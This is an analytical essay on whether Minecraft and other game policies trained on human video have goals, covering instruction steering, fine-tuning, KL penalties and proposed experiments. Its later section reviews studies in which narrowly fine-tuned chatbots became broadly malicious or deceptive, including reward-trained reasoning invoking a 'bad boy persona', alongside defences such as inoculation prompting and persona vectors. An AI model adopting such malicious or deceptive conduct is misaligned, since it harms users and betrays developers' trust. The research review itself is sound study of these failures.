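The main VPT policy takes no text, so it can't be given written instructions. But players often talk while they record, and about 17,000 hours of the web videos had closed captions. Baker and colleagues took a version of the pretrained policy with about 220 million parameters and trained it on these videos for four more passes, with the captions as an extra input. They cut each video into 30-second chunks and paired every frame in a chunk with everything the player said during it, plus the lines just before and after. A language model turned this text into 4,096 numbers, and a small new network fed them into the policy with each frame.

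The captions are commentary, so the policy learned from players announcing their own plans and never saw anyone receive an order. The test sentences took the same form, with "I'm going to" followed by one of seven endings: "dig as far as possible", "collect dirt", "explore", "make a house", "collect seeds", "find water" or "chop wood". The researchers ran the policy for 1,000 five-minute episodes with each sentence.

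The policy's behavior changed in several ways that a human reader would expect. It traveled significantly farther from its starting point when the text mentioned exploring or finding water. It collected substantially more seeds with the seed sentence and significantly more oak logs with the wood sentence, and it dug up a lot of dirt with the sentences about dirt and digging. The seed sentence also increased travel, probably because seeds come from grass, which does not grow everywhere. The water sentence reduced wood collection, and Baker and colleagues speculate that this is because there are no trees in water.

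The researchers could not use text to get the policy to gather flowers or hunt animals, although the main policy sometimes does both without any text. They note that these activities are rarer early in the game than collecting wood, dirt or seeds, and that hunting is much harder. After watching videos of the policy given the house sentence, they were not convinced that it was taking more steps toward building a house. They concluded that the policy was steerable, but too weakly for practical use.

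This is good evidence that the policy's apparent interest in seeds or wood depends partly on its input. It is weaker evidence that the policy models a player with an intention, because all seven sentences state an intention, and a network that had only linked the word "seeds" to hitting grass would give the same result. An experimenter could test between these explanations with sentences that mention seeds without any plan to collect them, such as "I've got enough seeds now" or "my brother keeps asking me to collect seeds". These should not send the policy to the grass if it models players, but they may work as well as the original if it has only learned a link between words and actions.

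#### The wooden pickaxe

Baker and colleagues also gave the policy an open crafting menu, various materials, and sentences such as "I'm going to craft a wooden axe". They found no significant effect of the sentences on which items it made. When the text mentioned a wooden pickaxe but the policy had the materials for a stronger stone one, it often made the stone one.

An onlooker might conclude that the policy wants good tools and overrules a bad suggestion. Baker and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that the policy mostly follows what players usually craft next with those materials. Early in the game, players make tools in a fairly fixed order, so the usual choice is very predictable. For an ideal predictor, a sentence $x$ shifts the odds between the two tools according to

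$$\frac{P(\text{wood} \mid h, x)}{P(\text{stone} \mid h, x)} = \frac{P(\text{wood} \mid h)}{P(\text{stone} \mid h)} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{wood}, h)}{P(x \mid \text{stone}, h)}$$

where $h$ is everything on the screen so far. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 95 percent of players in this position make the stone pickaxe, and that players who are about to make a wooden one are five times as likely to say the sentence. The odds are then $\tfrac{5}{95} \times 5$, or about 0.26, so the predictor still makes the stone pickaxe 79 percent of the time. The sentence would have to be 60 times as likely before a wooden pickaxe to bring this down to 24 percent. Captions are probably much weaker evidence than that, because players chat about other things and mention tools they made earlier.

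The wider result also supports this explanation, because the text made no clear difference to crafting. A policy that wanted good tools should have ignored requests for worse items but followed requests for equally good ones. A better test would use a situation where players usually choose the worse item, such as making another stone pickaxe to save scarce iron. A policy that wanted the best tool available would use the iron, while one that followed the average player would make the stone pickaxe.

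### STEVE-1 and the strength of an instruction

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) turned the pretrained VPT policy into STEVE-1, an agent that follows short instructions much more reliably. When Jucys and colleagues told STEVE-1 to chop trees in a village, it tore down a house.

Its training data contained 54 million frames, about a month of play, mostly from OpenAI's contractors and the rest from VPT agents. Very few of the recordings had instructions, so the researchers used hindsight relabeling. They picked a random moment in a recording and treated what the screen showed around that time as the goal of the frames leading up to it. If a player was digging a hole at that moment, the preceding frames became an example of how to reach that goal. A separate network, trained on a small set of labeled clips, translated written instructions into the same kind of visual goal. The computation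 cost only $60.

With the appropriate instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as a VPT agent without instructions. It also collected 3.3 times as much dirt, 8.1 times as many seeds and 4.4 times as much wood as the version of VPT trained on captions, which had twice as much time. It could reliably complete 12 of 13 early-game tasks.

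Much of STEVE-1's skill comes from the original pretraining. A network of the same design trained only on the relabeled recordings learned to collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. The instruction training added only about 1 percent to the computation already used for VPT. This suggests that the pretrained network's skills were not tied to one set of aims, since a little training was enough for written instructions to determine which skills it used.

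However, the instruction alone was often too weak. Like the captioned VPT, STEVE-1 tended to ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The researchers therefore ran the network twice at each step, once with the goal $g$ and once without, and exaggerated the difference. If $p_g(a)$ and $p_0(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ with and without the goal, the agent acts with probability

$$p(a) \propto p_g(a)\left(\frac{p_g(a)}{p_0(a)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

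where the operator chooses the strength $\lambda$. Suppose the agent can only walk or dig, and that the instruction to dig raises the probability of digging from 5 to 15 percent. With $\lambda = 0$, it digs 15 percent of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, it digs 37 percent of the time, and with $\lambda = 5$ about 99 percent. In the experiments, performance peaked when $\lambda$ was between 5 and 7, and the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as with $\lambda = 0$.

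The method makes the policy follow instructions more closely by making it behave less like the people it learned from. In the example, no group of players digs 99 percent of the time. By changing $\lambda$, the operator can make the agent seem more or less determined to dig without changing the network. An onlooker who used the agent's persistence to judge how much it wanted dirt would therefore mostly be measuring $\lambda$.

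The wording also changed how determined the agent seemed. It collected an average of 9.2 pieces when given "get dirt" and 26.7 when given "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". A person might also collect more after hearing "a ton", but the other phrases mostly repeat the request and would give a person who already understood it little reason to dig more.

STEVE-1 also did not work out from an instruction what the task required. It almost never built a tower when the researchers gave it only the visual goal of building one, but it succeeded half the time when they first gave it the goal of gathering dirt and then switched to the tower. It made wooden planks in 70 percent of attempts when they first told it to gather logs, and almost never otherwise. A person who wanted a tower would collect the material without being told. The agent may not have been aiming at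 a tower, or it may have been aiming at one without knowing how to build it. Lifshitz and colleagues say that it struggles with longer tasks in general, so the failure does not show which explanation is right.

#### Instructions in newer games

More recent agents, such as SIMA 2 (2025), which uses Google's Gemini model to follow instructions in open-world games, start from networks already trained on a great deal of language. In 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that tested how well 47 models, including general-purpose models and dedicated game agents, could choose a player's future actions in recordings of 100 expert players in 21 games. Adding written descriptions of what the player was trying to do over the next minute or two and over five to eight minutes raised the models' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points compared with video alone.

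Like the gain from short descriptions of a player's current action, this suggests that video leaves out information a predictor could use. But an AI model, not the players, wrote these descriptions after looking at the recordings, and it built the longer-term goals from descriptions of the shorter clips. Some of the gain may therefore come from descriptions that reveal what the player went on to do. The benchmark also tests whether models can pick what a player did, not whether a policy would drop its usual behavior when a new goal conflicts with it.

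### Predicting people without following their instructions

The clearest evidence that a model that predicts people well may make little use of information about what they are trying to do comes from a language model trained on psychology experiments, so it applies to video-trained policies only by analogy. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model from Meta's Llama family trained further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out each experiment as text, with the participants' instructions first and then their choices and the results. The training loss counted only the participants' responses, so this was behavioral cloning with text in place of a screen.

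Centaur predicted people who were not in its training data better than existing cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur typically gave the choice a participant made a probability of about 64 percent, and the cognitive models about 57 percent. It also did better in an experiment that replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. If Centaur predicts choices by working out what participants want, changing the instructions should change its predictions.

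Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. In one condition, they removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another, they removed everything except the participant's choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur's fit to the human choices fell in every condition. It still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks with only the instructions removed or replaced, and on two tasks with only the choices left.

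Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The condition that orders the model to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They argue that a model that followed the order would always choose J. But Centaur was trained to predict participants, and the text still showed participants choosing other letters. A good predictor would infer that these people were not following the order. The result therefore shows that Centaur does not obey instructions, which it was not trained to do, but it may still understand them.

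Removing the instructions also leaves much of the task visible. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees in a garden, and the record of a trial includes the points a participant received and the points she would have received for the other choice. A reader could guess from this that she wants points.

The condition with only the choices is harder to explain away, because no reader could tell from a list of letters what the participants wanted. Centaur must have used patterns in the letters, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice or to alternate. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu similarly found that Centaur beats the cognitive models even with no task in its input, but does worse than them on other tasks without the history of choices.

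#### Running Centaur on its own choices

Most of these tests had Centaur predict a real participant's next choice from everything the participant had done so far. A game policy's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, so feeding Centaur's own choices back into it is a closer analogy. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, using a task where one of two options gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After 50 trials, the probabilities swap without warning. People usually notice after several trials and switch.

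Like the driving policy that copies its last action, a model that ignores the payoffs can predict such a person very well. In an idealized case, she chooses the first option 50 times and then the second 50 times, so she switches only once. A model that always gives her previous choice a probability of 98 percent predicts nearly every trial correctly, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives her actual choices is about 94 percent. But when the model makes its own choices, it switches at random about once in 50 trials, regardless of which option pays.

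Centaur behaved somewhat like this. It predicted the choices in this task better than the original Llama did, although the choices came from a simple learning model rather than a person. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same option, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama adapted more like the learning model.

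The evidence is mixed. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own choices in a task where players must balance trying a less familiar option against choosing the one that seems best. It earned about as many points as people did (54.1 versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tested it on the same task and found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more choices left. The two groups used different measures, so Centaur may have matched people's average results without adapting as they do to the number of choices left.

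Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. This claim goes further than Liu and Ding's tests support. Centaur's predictions got worse whenever they removed information about the task, so it must use some of that information. But the tests show that a model can predict behavior accurately while capturing poorly what people are trying to achieve. Baker and colleagues' caption test relied on more than prediction, because their policy had to act on its own history for five minutes.

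### People also change their goals when asked

One could object that responding to instructions does not distinguish policies from people. Baker and colleagues told some of their contractors to build a house, and they did, but this does not show that the contractors had no goals of their own.

But a contractor cooperates because of her other goals. She builds the house because she wants to be paid, and she would probably stop if the payments stopped. Her goals in the game change, but she still wants to be paid. STEVE-1 needs no such goal to cooperate, because its training directly linked each visual goal to the actions that came before it. The question is therefore whether anything in a policy stays the same when its instructions change.

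People keep some aims almost regardless of what they are asked to do. A player who agrees to collect seeds will still walk around lava and eat when she is hungry. An experimenter could give STEVE-1 many unrelated instructions and check whether it keeps avoiding lava, but a pure predictor would also pass this test, because nearly all players avoid lava whatever they are doing. The experimenter could also give the captioned VPT a sentence that implies an unusual player, such as "I'm going to die on purpose so I wake up back at my bed". A predictor should then become more careless, but so would many people, since dying in a game has few consequences. The experimenter should therefore give the same requests to contractors. A humanlike policy should abandon its usual aims on roughly the same requests as the contractors do.

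People also resist instructions, either by refusing or by agreeing and then doing as little as possible. STEVE-1 can seem to do the same when it ignores an instruction and carries on as before. Experimenters can measure this apparent resistance by raising the strength $\lambda$ until the agent follows the instruction. In the example where the agent walks or digs, a $\lambda$ of about 1.4 makes digging as likely as walking. If the agent normally walked 99.9 percent of the time and the instruction multiplied the odds of digging by the same factor, $\lambda$ would have to be about 4.7. A common habit is therefore hard to override even if no goal lies behind it. Resistance would suggest a goal only if the agent held on to an outcome more firmly than to equally common habits, and reached that outcome by several different routes.

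People also tend to return to interrupted tasks. Someone who is asked for seeds while building a bridge may go back to the bridge afterwards. This would be a revealing test for a policy built on VPT, because the version that Jucys and colleagues studied has a memory of only about six seconds. After five minutes of collecting seeds, its memory would contain nothing about the bridge. If it went back to bridge building somewhere out of sight of the old bridge, the tendency would have to come from its weights. To rule out that it builds bridges there anyway, the experimenter would then have to run it from the same place without the earlier bridge.

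*GROOT* (2023), a paper on a different Minecraft agent that follows instructions, reports that the reward-trained version of VPT starts its usual routine of chopping trees and making tools wherever researchers place it. This persistence comes from changes to its weights. Its network has no input for instructions, so researchers can't test whether a request would stop it.

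## What further training does to apparent goals

The reward-trained version of VPT acquired its fixed routine through fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained network on narrower data or on a reward. Fine-tuning changes the weights, where an internalized goal would have to be stored, so an experimenter can train a policy on something else and see what happens to its apparent goal. But training can also destroy skills, and a policy that has lost the ability to hunt looks much like one that no longer has the goal of getting food.

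### More imitation, on narrower play

Baker and colleagues first fine-tuned the VPT policy by cloning two narrower sets of recordings. For one set, contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house from scratch, mainly out of wood, sand and dirt. The other was a selection of the original web videos whose descriptions contained phrases such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". The table shows how many times more of each item the policy collected or made after each kind of training.

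| Item | After early-game videos | After house building |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks | 6.1 | 59 |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafting | 5.5 | 59 |

The early-game videos only refined skills the policy already had. After training on the house-building recordings, the policy also began to place a crafting table, make wooden tools, mine cobblestone with a wooden pickaxe, and make stone tools, which takes proficient players a median of 2.3 minutes. This training took about six hours on 16 graphics processors.

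The house-building recordings can't have taught all of this by themselves, because a network trained only on them did far worse. Stone tools appeared only when the network had first trained on all 70,000 hours of web video. The pretrained policy's play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but the longer pretraining ran, the better the policy played after fine-tuning. Pretraining must have added abilities that the policy rarely used before fine-tuning. The same could be true of aims, so if a pretrained policy never pursues something, that is only weak evidence that the network contains nothing corresponding to that aim.

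The fine-tuned policy made so many crafting tables that it is doubtful it wanted to build a house. If the factor of 213 applies to the 0.19 tables an hour that the pretrained policy made, the fine-tuned policy made about 40 an hour, when a builder needs one or two. That is over seven times as many as the contractors made in ordinary play. A policy that predicts what a player would do next might make too many if it often forgot the table it had just left behind, because a player who has planks and no table in view is usually about to make one.

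The fine-tuned policy also hunted animals and raided villages more often, although building a small wooden house requires neither. On the predictor hypothesis, the recordings may have shifted the policy toward a more experienced player, who knows where to find food and loot. A simpler explanation is that the recordings may have helped the policy adapt to how the test world looks, since they came from the same game engine the researchers used for testing. After a few steps of fine-tuning on the house recordings, networks of all sizes also predicted the contractors' other play better. The policy may have hunted more because it could recognize animals more reliably.

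### A reward for a diamond pickaxe

Unlike cloning, training on a reward changes the weights according to the results of the policy's own actions. This makes it more plausible that the policy will come to steer toward an outcome, although the CoinRun experiments showed that the outcome may not be the one its developers intended.

Baker and colleagues rewarded a version of VPT for obtaining a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes. They also rewarded the model for obtaining the items a player needs along the way. Each of the first eight logs earned 1/8 of a point, a stone pickaxe earned 1 point, and an iron pickaxe earned 4. Each diamond earned 8/3 points and each diamond pickaxe earned 8, with no limit on how many counted.

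A network that started from random weights received almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably. A network that started from the pretrained policy learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but did not learn to smelt the ore. The best result came from fine-tuning on the early-game videos and then training on the reward for about 1.4 million episodes. This policy made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20 percent and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. For people given the same objective, the figures were 57, 15 and 12 percent.

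The policy fell behind people at the last step. About four in five people who found diamonds went on to make the pickaxe, but the policy made it about one time in eight after finding diamonds. People collect diamonds in this task because they need them for the pickaxe. The policy earned as much for three diamonds as for the pickaxe, so training may have taught it to value diamonds for their own sake. But it may instead have found fewer than the three diamonds the pickaxe requires, or run out of time.

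The choice of human recordings still mattered after hundreds of thousands of episodes of training on reward, even though it had affected only a few hours or days of imitation. In preliminary runs, the house-building policy earned reward faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after about 800,000 episodes.

#### What the penalty does

Throughout these runs, Baker and colleagues penalized the policy for departing from the pretrained one. They added to the training loss

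$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{pt}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \rho \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{pt}}(a \mid h)\,\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{pt}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{pt}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reward training, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is large when the new policy gives very little probability to something the old one often did.

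Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, even with the best of the five learning rates tried. The policy obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the early-game policy could already get. Baker and colleagues suggest that the policy forgot skills before it could benefit from them. While it was learning to chop and make planks more reliably, it never got as far as making a wooden pickaxe, so the reward did nothing to preserve its latent ability to make one.

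The penalty weakened during training. Its strength began at 0.2, and the researchers multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 iterations, so at the end it was

$$0.2 \times 0.9995^{4000} \approx 0.2 \times 0.135 \approx 0.027$$

The penalty for departing from the pretrained policy halved about every 1,400 iterations. A strong penalty had kept the policy from optimizing the reward, and a weak one had failed to protect its skills. Baker and colleagues write that the decay protects skills early on but lets the policy eventually maximize the reward, however far that takes it from the pretrained policy. That holds given enough training, but in the experiment the penalty never reached zero.

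A simplified case shows which human habits the penalty preserves. Suppose that in some situation each action $a$ has a value $A(a)$ for earning future reward, and that training finds the best balance between value and penalty. At that balance, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, which means that $A(a) + \rho\,\pi_{\mathrm{pt}}(a)/\pi(a)$ equals the same number $\mu$ for every action. The policy's probabilities are then

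$$\pi(a) = \frac{\rho\,\pi_{\mathrm{pt}}(a)}{\mu - A(a)}$$

where $\mu$ makes them add up to 1. Say the pretrained policy picks a flower 20 percent of the time when it passes one and otherwise walks on, and that walking on is worth 0.1 points more. With $\rho = 0.2$, the new policy picks the flower 14 percent of the time, and with $\rho = 0.027$ about 4 percent. But if the flower costs nothing, the values are equal and the policy picks it 20 percent of the time, no matter how small $\rho$ is.

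Baker and colleagues intended this effect. They wanted the policy to act like the pretrained one wherever its actions had equal estimated value, because human behavior is a better way to explore Minecraft than random keypresses. The penalty therefore preserves human habits that have no effect on the reward. If a reward-trained policy still stops for flowers, this may only be because the penalty keeps it close to the pretrained policy, so the behavior is not evidence that an interest in flowers has survived.

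### Whether skills outlast ends

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied a similar penalty in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. They started with a policy trained to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, so it had no human habits to lose. It scored about 5,000 points. Training it further on the score alone made it worse, but adding a penalty for departing from the original policy raised its score to over 10,000.

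One part of the dungeon contains puzzles in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Solving them brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that is crucial later. Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed the agent's ability to solve them. The penalty preserved that ability poorly because it applied only in situations the agent reached, and early in training the agent never got that far. Training on AutoAscend's recorded moves did preserve the skill, because the agent kept rehearsing it.

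Reward training could similarly change VPT's habits in places it has stopped visiting. A policy that heads underground for iron and diamonds visits few villages, so a penalty computed on its own play would do little to preserve its earlier behavior there. An outcome can also survive without the original behavior. In experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, a simulated robot that had been fine-tuned regained its ability to push an object around a wall, but it gave a lower probability to the movements it had made before. Anyone checking whether a goal has survived should therefore record both outcomes and movements.

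Robot developers face the same trade-off when they fine-tune on people's preferences. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, *FDPP* reports that a strong penalty left the policy almost unchanged, while with a weak penalty it satisfied the preferences but forgot the original task. The new reward did not measure performance on that task, so only the penalty preserved the policy's ability to do it.

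There is good evidence that VPT's skills survived further training. The reward-trained policy explored caves, returned to crafting tables it had placed and burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel, as experienced players do. But it also dropped some useful behavior. The researchers rewarded it for obtaining coal, torches and a few extra logs because a player would want them, yet it rarely collected the extra logs, placed torches or used coal for smelting.

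It is much less clear whether the policy kept human goals, because Baker and colleagues mainly report its progress toward the pickaxe, not whether it still picked flowers or ate berries. Its consistent routine suggests that the reward had replaced those goals, but the policy could have kept other aims and had no time to pursue them in a ten-minute episode.

The reward also sets how far ahead it pays to plan. Baker and colleagues discounted later reward by a factor of 0.999 per frame, and the game runs at 20 frames a second, so a reward one minute away counts for

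$$0.999^{1200} \approx 0.30$$

of its value. Someone who gathers stone now for a castle next week has a reason that this training could not reinforce. Krueger worried that an imitator might learn to plan over a longer period than the people it copied. Reward training can also shorten the period, and here the developers choose it directly.

#### Holding drivers to a human pace

A recent study shows that a penalty can preserve some human driving habits even where the reward favors dropping them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers against copies of themselves. A driver gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. Some drivers also incurred a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving.

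The drivers without the penalty reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the drivers with it. The unpenalized drivers hurried because discounting made a quick arrival worth more than a slow one. The penalized drivers kept greater distances and yielded at intersections. When the other cars repeated recorded human trips, the penalized drivers caused collisions in 0.6 to 0.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.1 percent for the unpenalized drivers.

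These drivers started from random weights, so they had no human aims for the reward to replace. Their courtesy came from the penalty for departing from a person's probable actions. A driver that yields because of this penalty could look considerate without having any aim that involves the other car. The result therefore shows that developers can easily preserve human manners, but not that human goals persist through reward training.

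### Narrow training with broad effects in language models

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change apparent goals beyond the training task is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that chatbots fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations. The training data paired 6,000 requests for help with Python programs with replies containing security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These findings concern chatbots, so they apply to video-trained policies only by analogy.

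Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, and the same insecure code had little effect when the request presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out how little the two insecure-code datasets differ. Their code is nearly identical, so the broad change must depend largely on the intent that the conversation implies.

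Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, the subtle ones slightly more, while correct answers did not. A model that had learned to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

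Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. This is closer to what Baker and colleagues did with VPT, because the model received only a score and no examples of bad behavior to copy. It still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or similar characters. Wang and colleagues see the effect of such a simple signal as a hint that the model already represented misaligned characters before this training.

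Narrow training does not always cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues used real coding tasks that a model could cheat on, the model became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was somewhat incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on about 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment. If narrow training gives a chatbot new goals, they are evidently not yet very robust.

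#### Asking for the bad behavior

The security-course control suggested a preventive method called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on bad examples, each preceded by an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they tested the model without the instruction, it showed almost no broad misalignment, although it still wrote insecure code.

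The instruction's content matters. A description of the model's habit of putting subtle errors in code also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that did not mention errors failed. In a simpler case, the researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. The model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

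Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure on the network to change in general. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives a related explanation, in which each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Imagine that a network initially gives odds of 99 to 1 that it is writing as an honest programmer, and that honest programmers put flaws in 1 percent of their programs while malicious ones do so in 50 percent. Each unrequested flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 50:

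$$\tfrac{1}{99} \times 50 \approx 0.5, \qquad \tfrac{1}{99} \times 50 \times 50 \approx 25$$

Two examples would be enough to make the malicious character the better guess. If the user asks for a flawed program, an honest programmer is about as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the odds barely change. Real training changes weights gradually and need not follow this calculation, but the calculation shows how training on the same code can have different effects depending on whether the user asked for the flaws.

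Anthropic's research gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning selects a different character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find the pattern of network activity that goes with a trait, such as malice or flattery. The researchers compare activity during responses that show the trait with activity during responses that do not:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no trait}}$$

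Adding $v$ to the activity of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, made them show the trait. Anthropic then fine-tuned models on data, such as wrong answers to math problems, that would normally cause bad traits. Adding $v$ during this training made the models less likely to acquire the trait. The researchers compare this to a vaccine, since training no longer has to produce the change. Subtracting $v$ after training also suppressed the trait but made the models less capable.

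*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a more direct test, using a small set of such directions that existed before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model that had no harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of cases.

#### Two complications

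Harmful fine-tuning may do more than change a model's character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, their answers moved toward the extremes of the scale whichever character they were playing, which suggests that the training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. A model with this damage might behave badly without having adopted a villainous character.

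The repairs may also be incomplete. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which inoculation, later training on benign data, and mixing harmless examples into the harmful ones all hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training. Tan and colleagues similarly found that an instruction like "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. Researchers checking whether fine-tuning has removed an apparent goal should therefore also test the policy in situations like those where it learned the goal.

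### Looking for the same effect in games and robots

No published study appears to show emergent misalignment in a game or robot policy cloned from human behavior. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) comes closest, but it concerns models that combine images with language. The text used to train such models includes descriptions of villains, and developers have usually also trained the models to behave well. The VPT policy had neither kind of training, so it is unclear what a broadly misaligned version of it would do.

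Selecting a character does carry over to games in a milder form. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) describes a game agent that cloned human play and reached each of three jump pads about as often as people did. Further training then made it play more often in one chosen way, which it could already do. The paper compares this to aligning a chatbot, since a clone of all players also copies the malicious and incompetent ones.

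Reward training might do the same to VPT on a larger scale. People who get a diamond pickaxe in ten minutes are usually playing for speed, and they probably ignore flowers, leave their houses unfinished and take what they want from villages. If the reward favored that kind of player, the policy might adopt all these habits, including ones that don't help it get diamonds. We can't tell from the villager killings whether this happened, because nobody has run the same scenes on the version from before reward training.

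Researchers could test for inoculation in a policy that takes text, such as STEVE-1, by fine-tuning one copy on recordings of players wrecking villages and another on the same recordings with the caption "my friend asked me to clear this village". They would then test both copies with the same neutral text. The captions should matter if the policy models a player's reasons, but should make little difference if it has only linked the sight of a village to hitting it.

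### Tracking habits that the reward ignores

A more general test would reward a policy for one narrow task and then measure human habits that neither help nor hinder that task. Nobody seems to have run this test on a policy pretrained on video. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how humanlike their drivers were, but those drivers had no earlier training whose effects could fade, and pace and yielding both affected the reward. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) comes closer to this test. It tracked eight traits of a language model, including optimism and skepticism, while training the model toward pairs of traits such as playfulness and brevity.

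The experimenter has to choose the reward carefully, because almost any detour takes time, and with discounting, delay reduces the return. She could give one point at the end of a ten-minute episode if the policy has at least ten logs, with no discounting and no reward for extra logs. Any policy that can meet this quota early then has several minutes in which picking flowers, exploring, visiting villages or hunting doesn't affect its reward. She should confirm this by removing each habit in turn and checking that the policy meets the quota just as often.

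She would need at least three versions of the training:

- In the main version, the policy trains on the logs reward without a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. Logs are a good choice because they were among the few items that VPT still collected when Baker and colleagues removed the penalty.
- Another copy trains on the same reward with the penalty. The flower example predicts that it will keep its neutral habits whatever its goals are, so it shows how much humanlike behavior the penalty preserves by itself.
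- A control copy earns a point in every episode regardless of what it does. Any habits it loses must have drifted because of training noise.

The hypotheses imply different results in the main version. If the policy had internalized several human goals, it should meet the quota and keep pursuing the others, using new routes when the experimenter blocks the usual ones. If the policy predicts players and the reward selects a kind of player, habits that go together among people should change together. For example, if players in the videos who gather a lot of wood rarely visit villages, the policy should also visit villages less, even though the reward doesn't depend on village visits. If the policy has only learned cues and responses, its behavior should change mostly in scenes like those where it earned reward, and its other habits should drift about as much as in the control.

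The predictions overlap somewhat. A policy that loses a neutral habit may have forgotten how to perform it, as in NetHack. To test this, the experimenter should place the policy beside a village or an animal and train it on a few recordings of the habit. If the habit returns after far less training than a new one requires, the skill probably survived, though this would not show that a goal survived too. The experimenter should also record new habits. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) lists spinning and shaking among the unhumanlike habits of agents trained on rewards. If the policy starts to spin after it has its ten logs, the reward cannot be the reason, since spinning does not affect it, and neither can a goal copied from players.

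If the pretrained policy picks flowers in 20 percent of episodes, the experiment would need about 200 episodes in each condition to detect a fall to 10 percent. The experimenter should also repeat the training from several random seeds, because Baker and colleagues report results from single training runs. If she tests 20 habits at the usual 5 percent threshold, one would expect about one false alarm, so she should write down beforehand which habits she expects to change and in which direction. She can work out what the predictor hypothesis predicts by measuring, in the videos, how each habit varies with the amount of wood players collect.

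## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can record the numbers a policy's network computes at each layer while it plays, look for a pattern that goes with some aim, and then change the pattern to see what the policy does. They cannot inspect a human player this way. The method could distinguish policies that behave alike for different reasons, which Block thought behavioral tests could not do.

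### What a finding has to show

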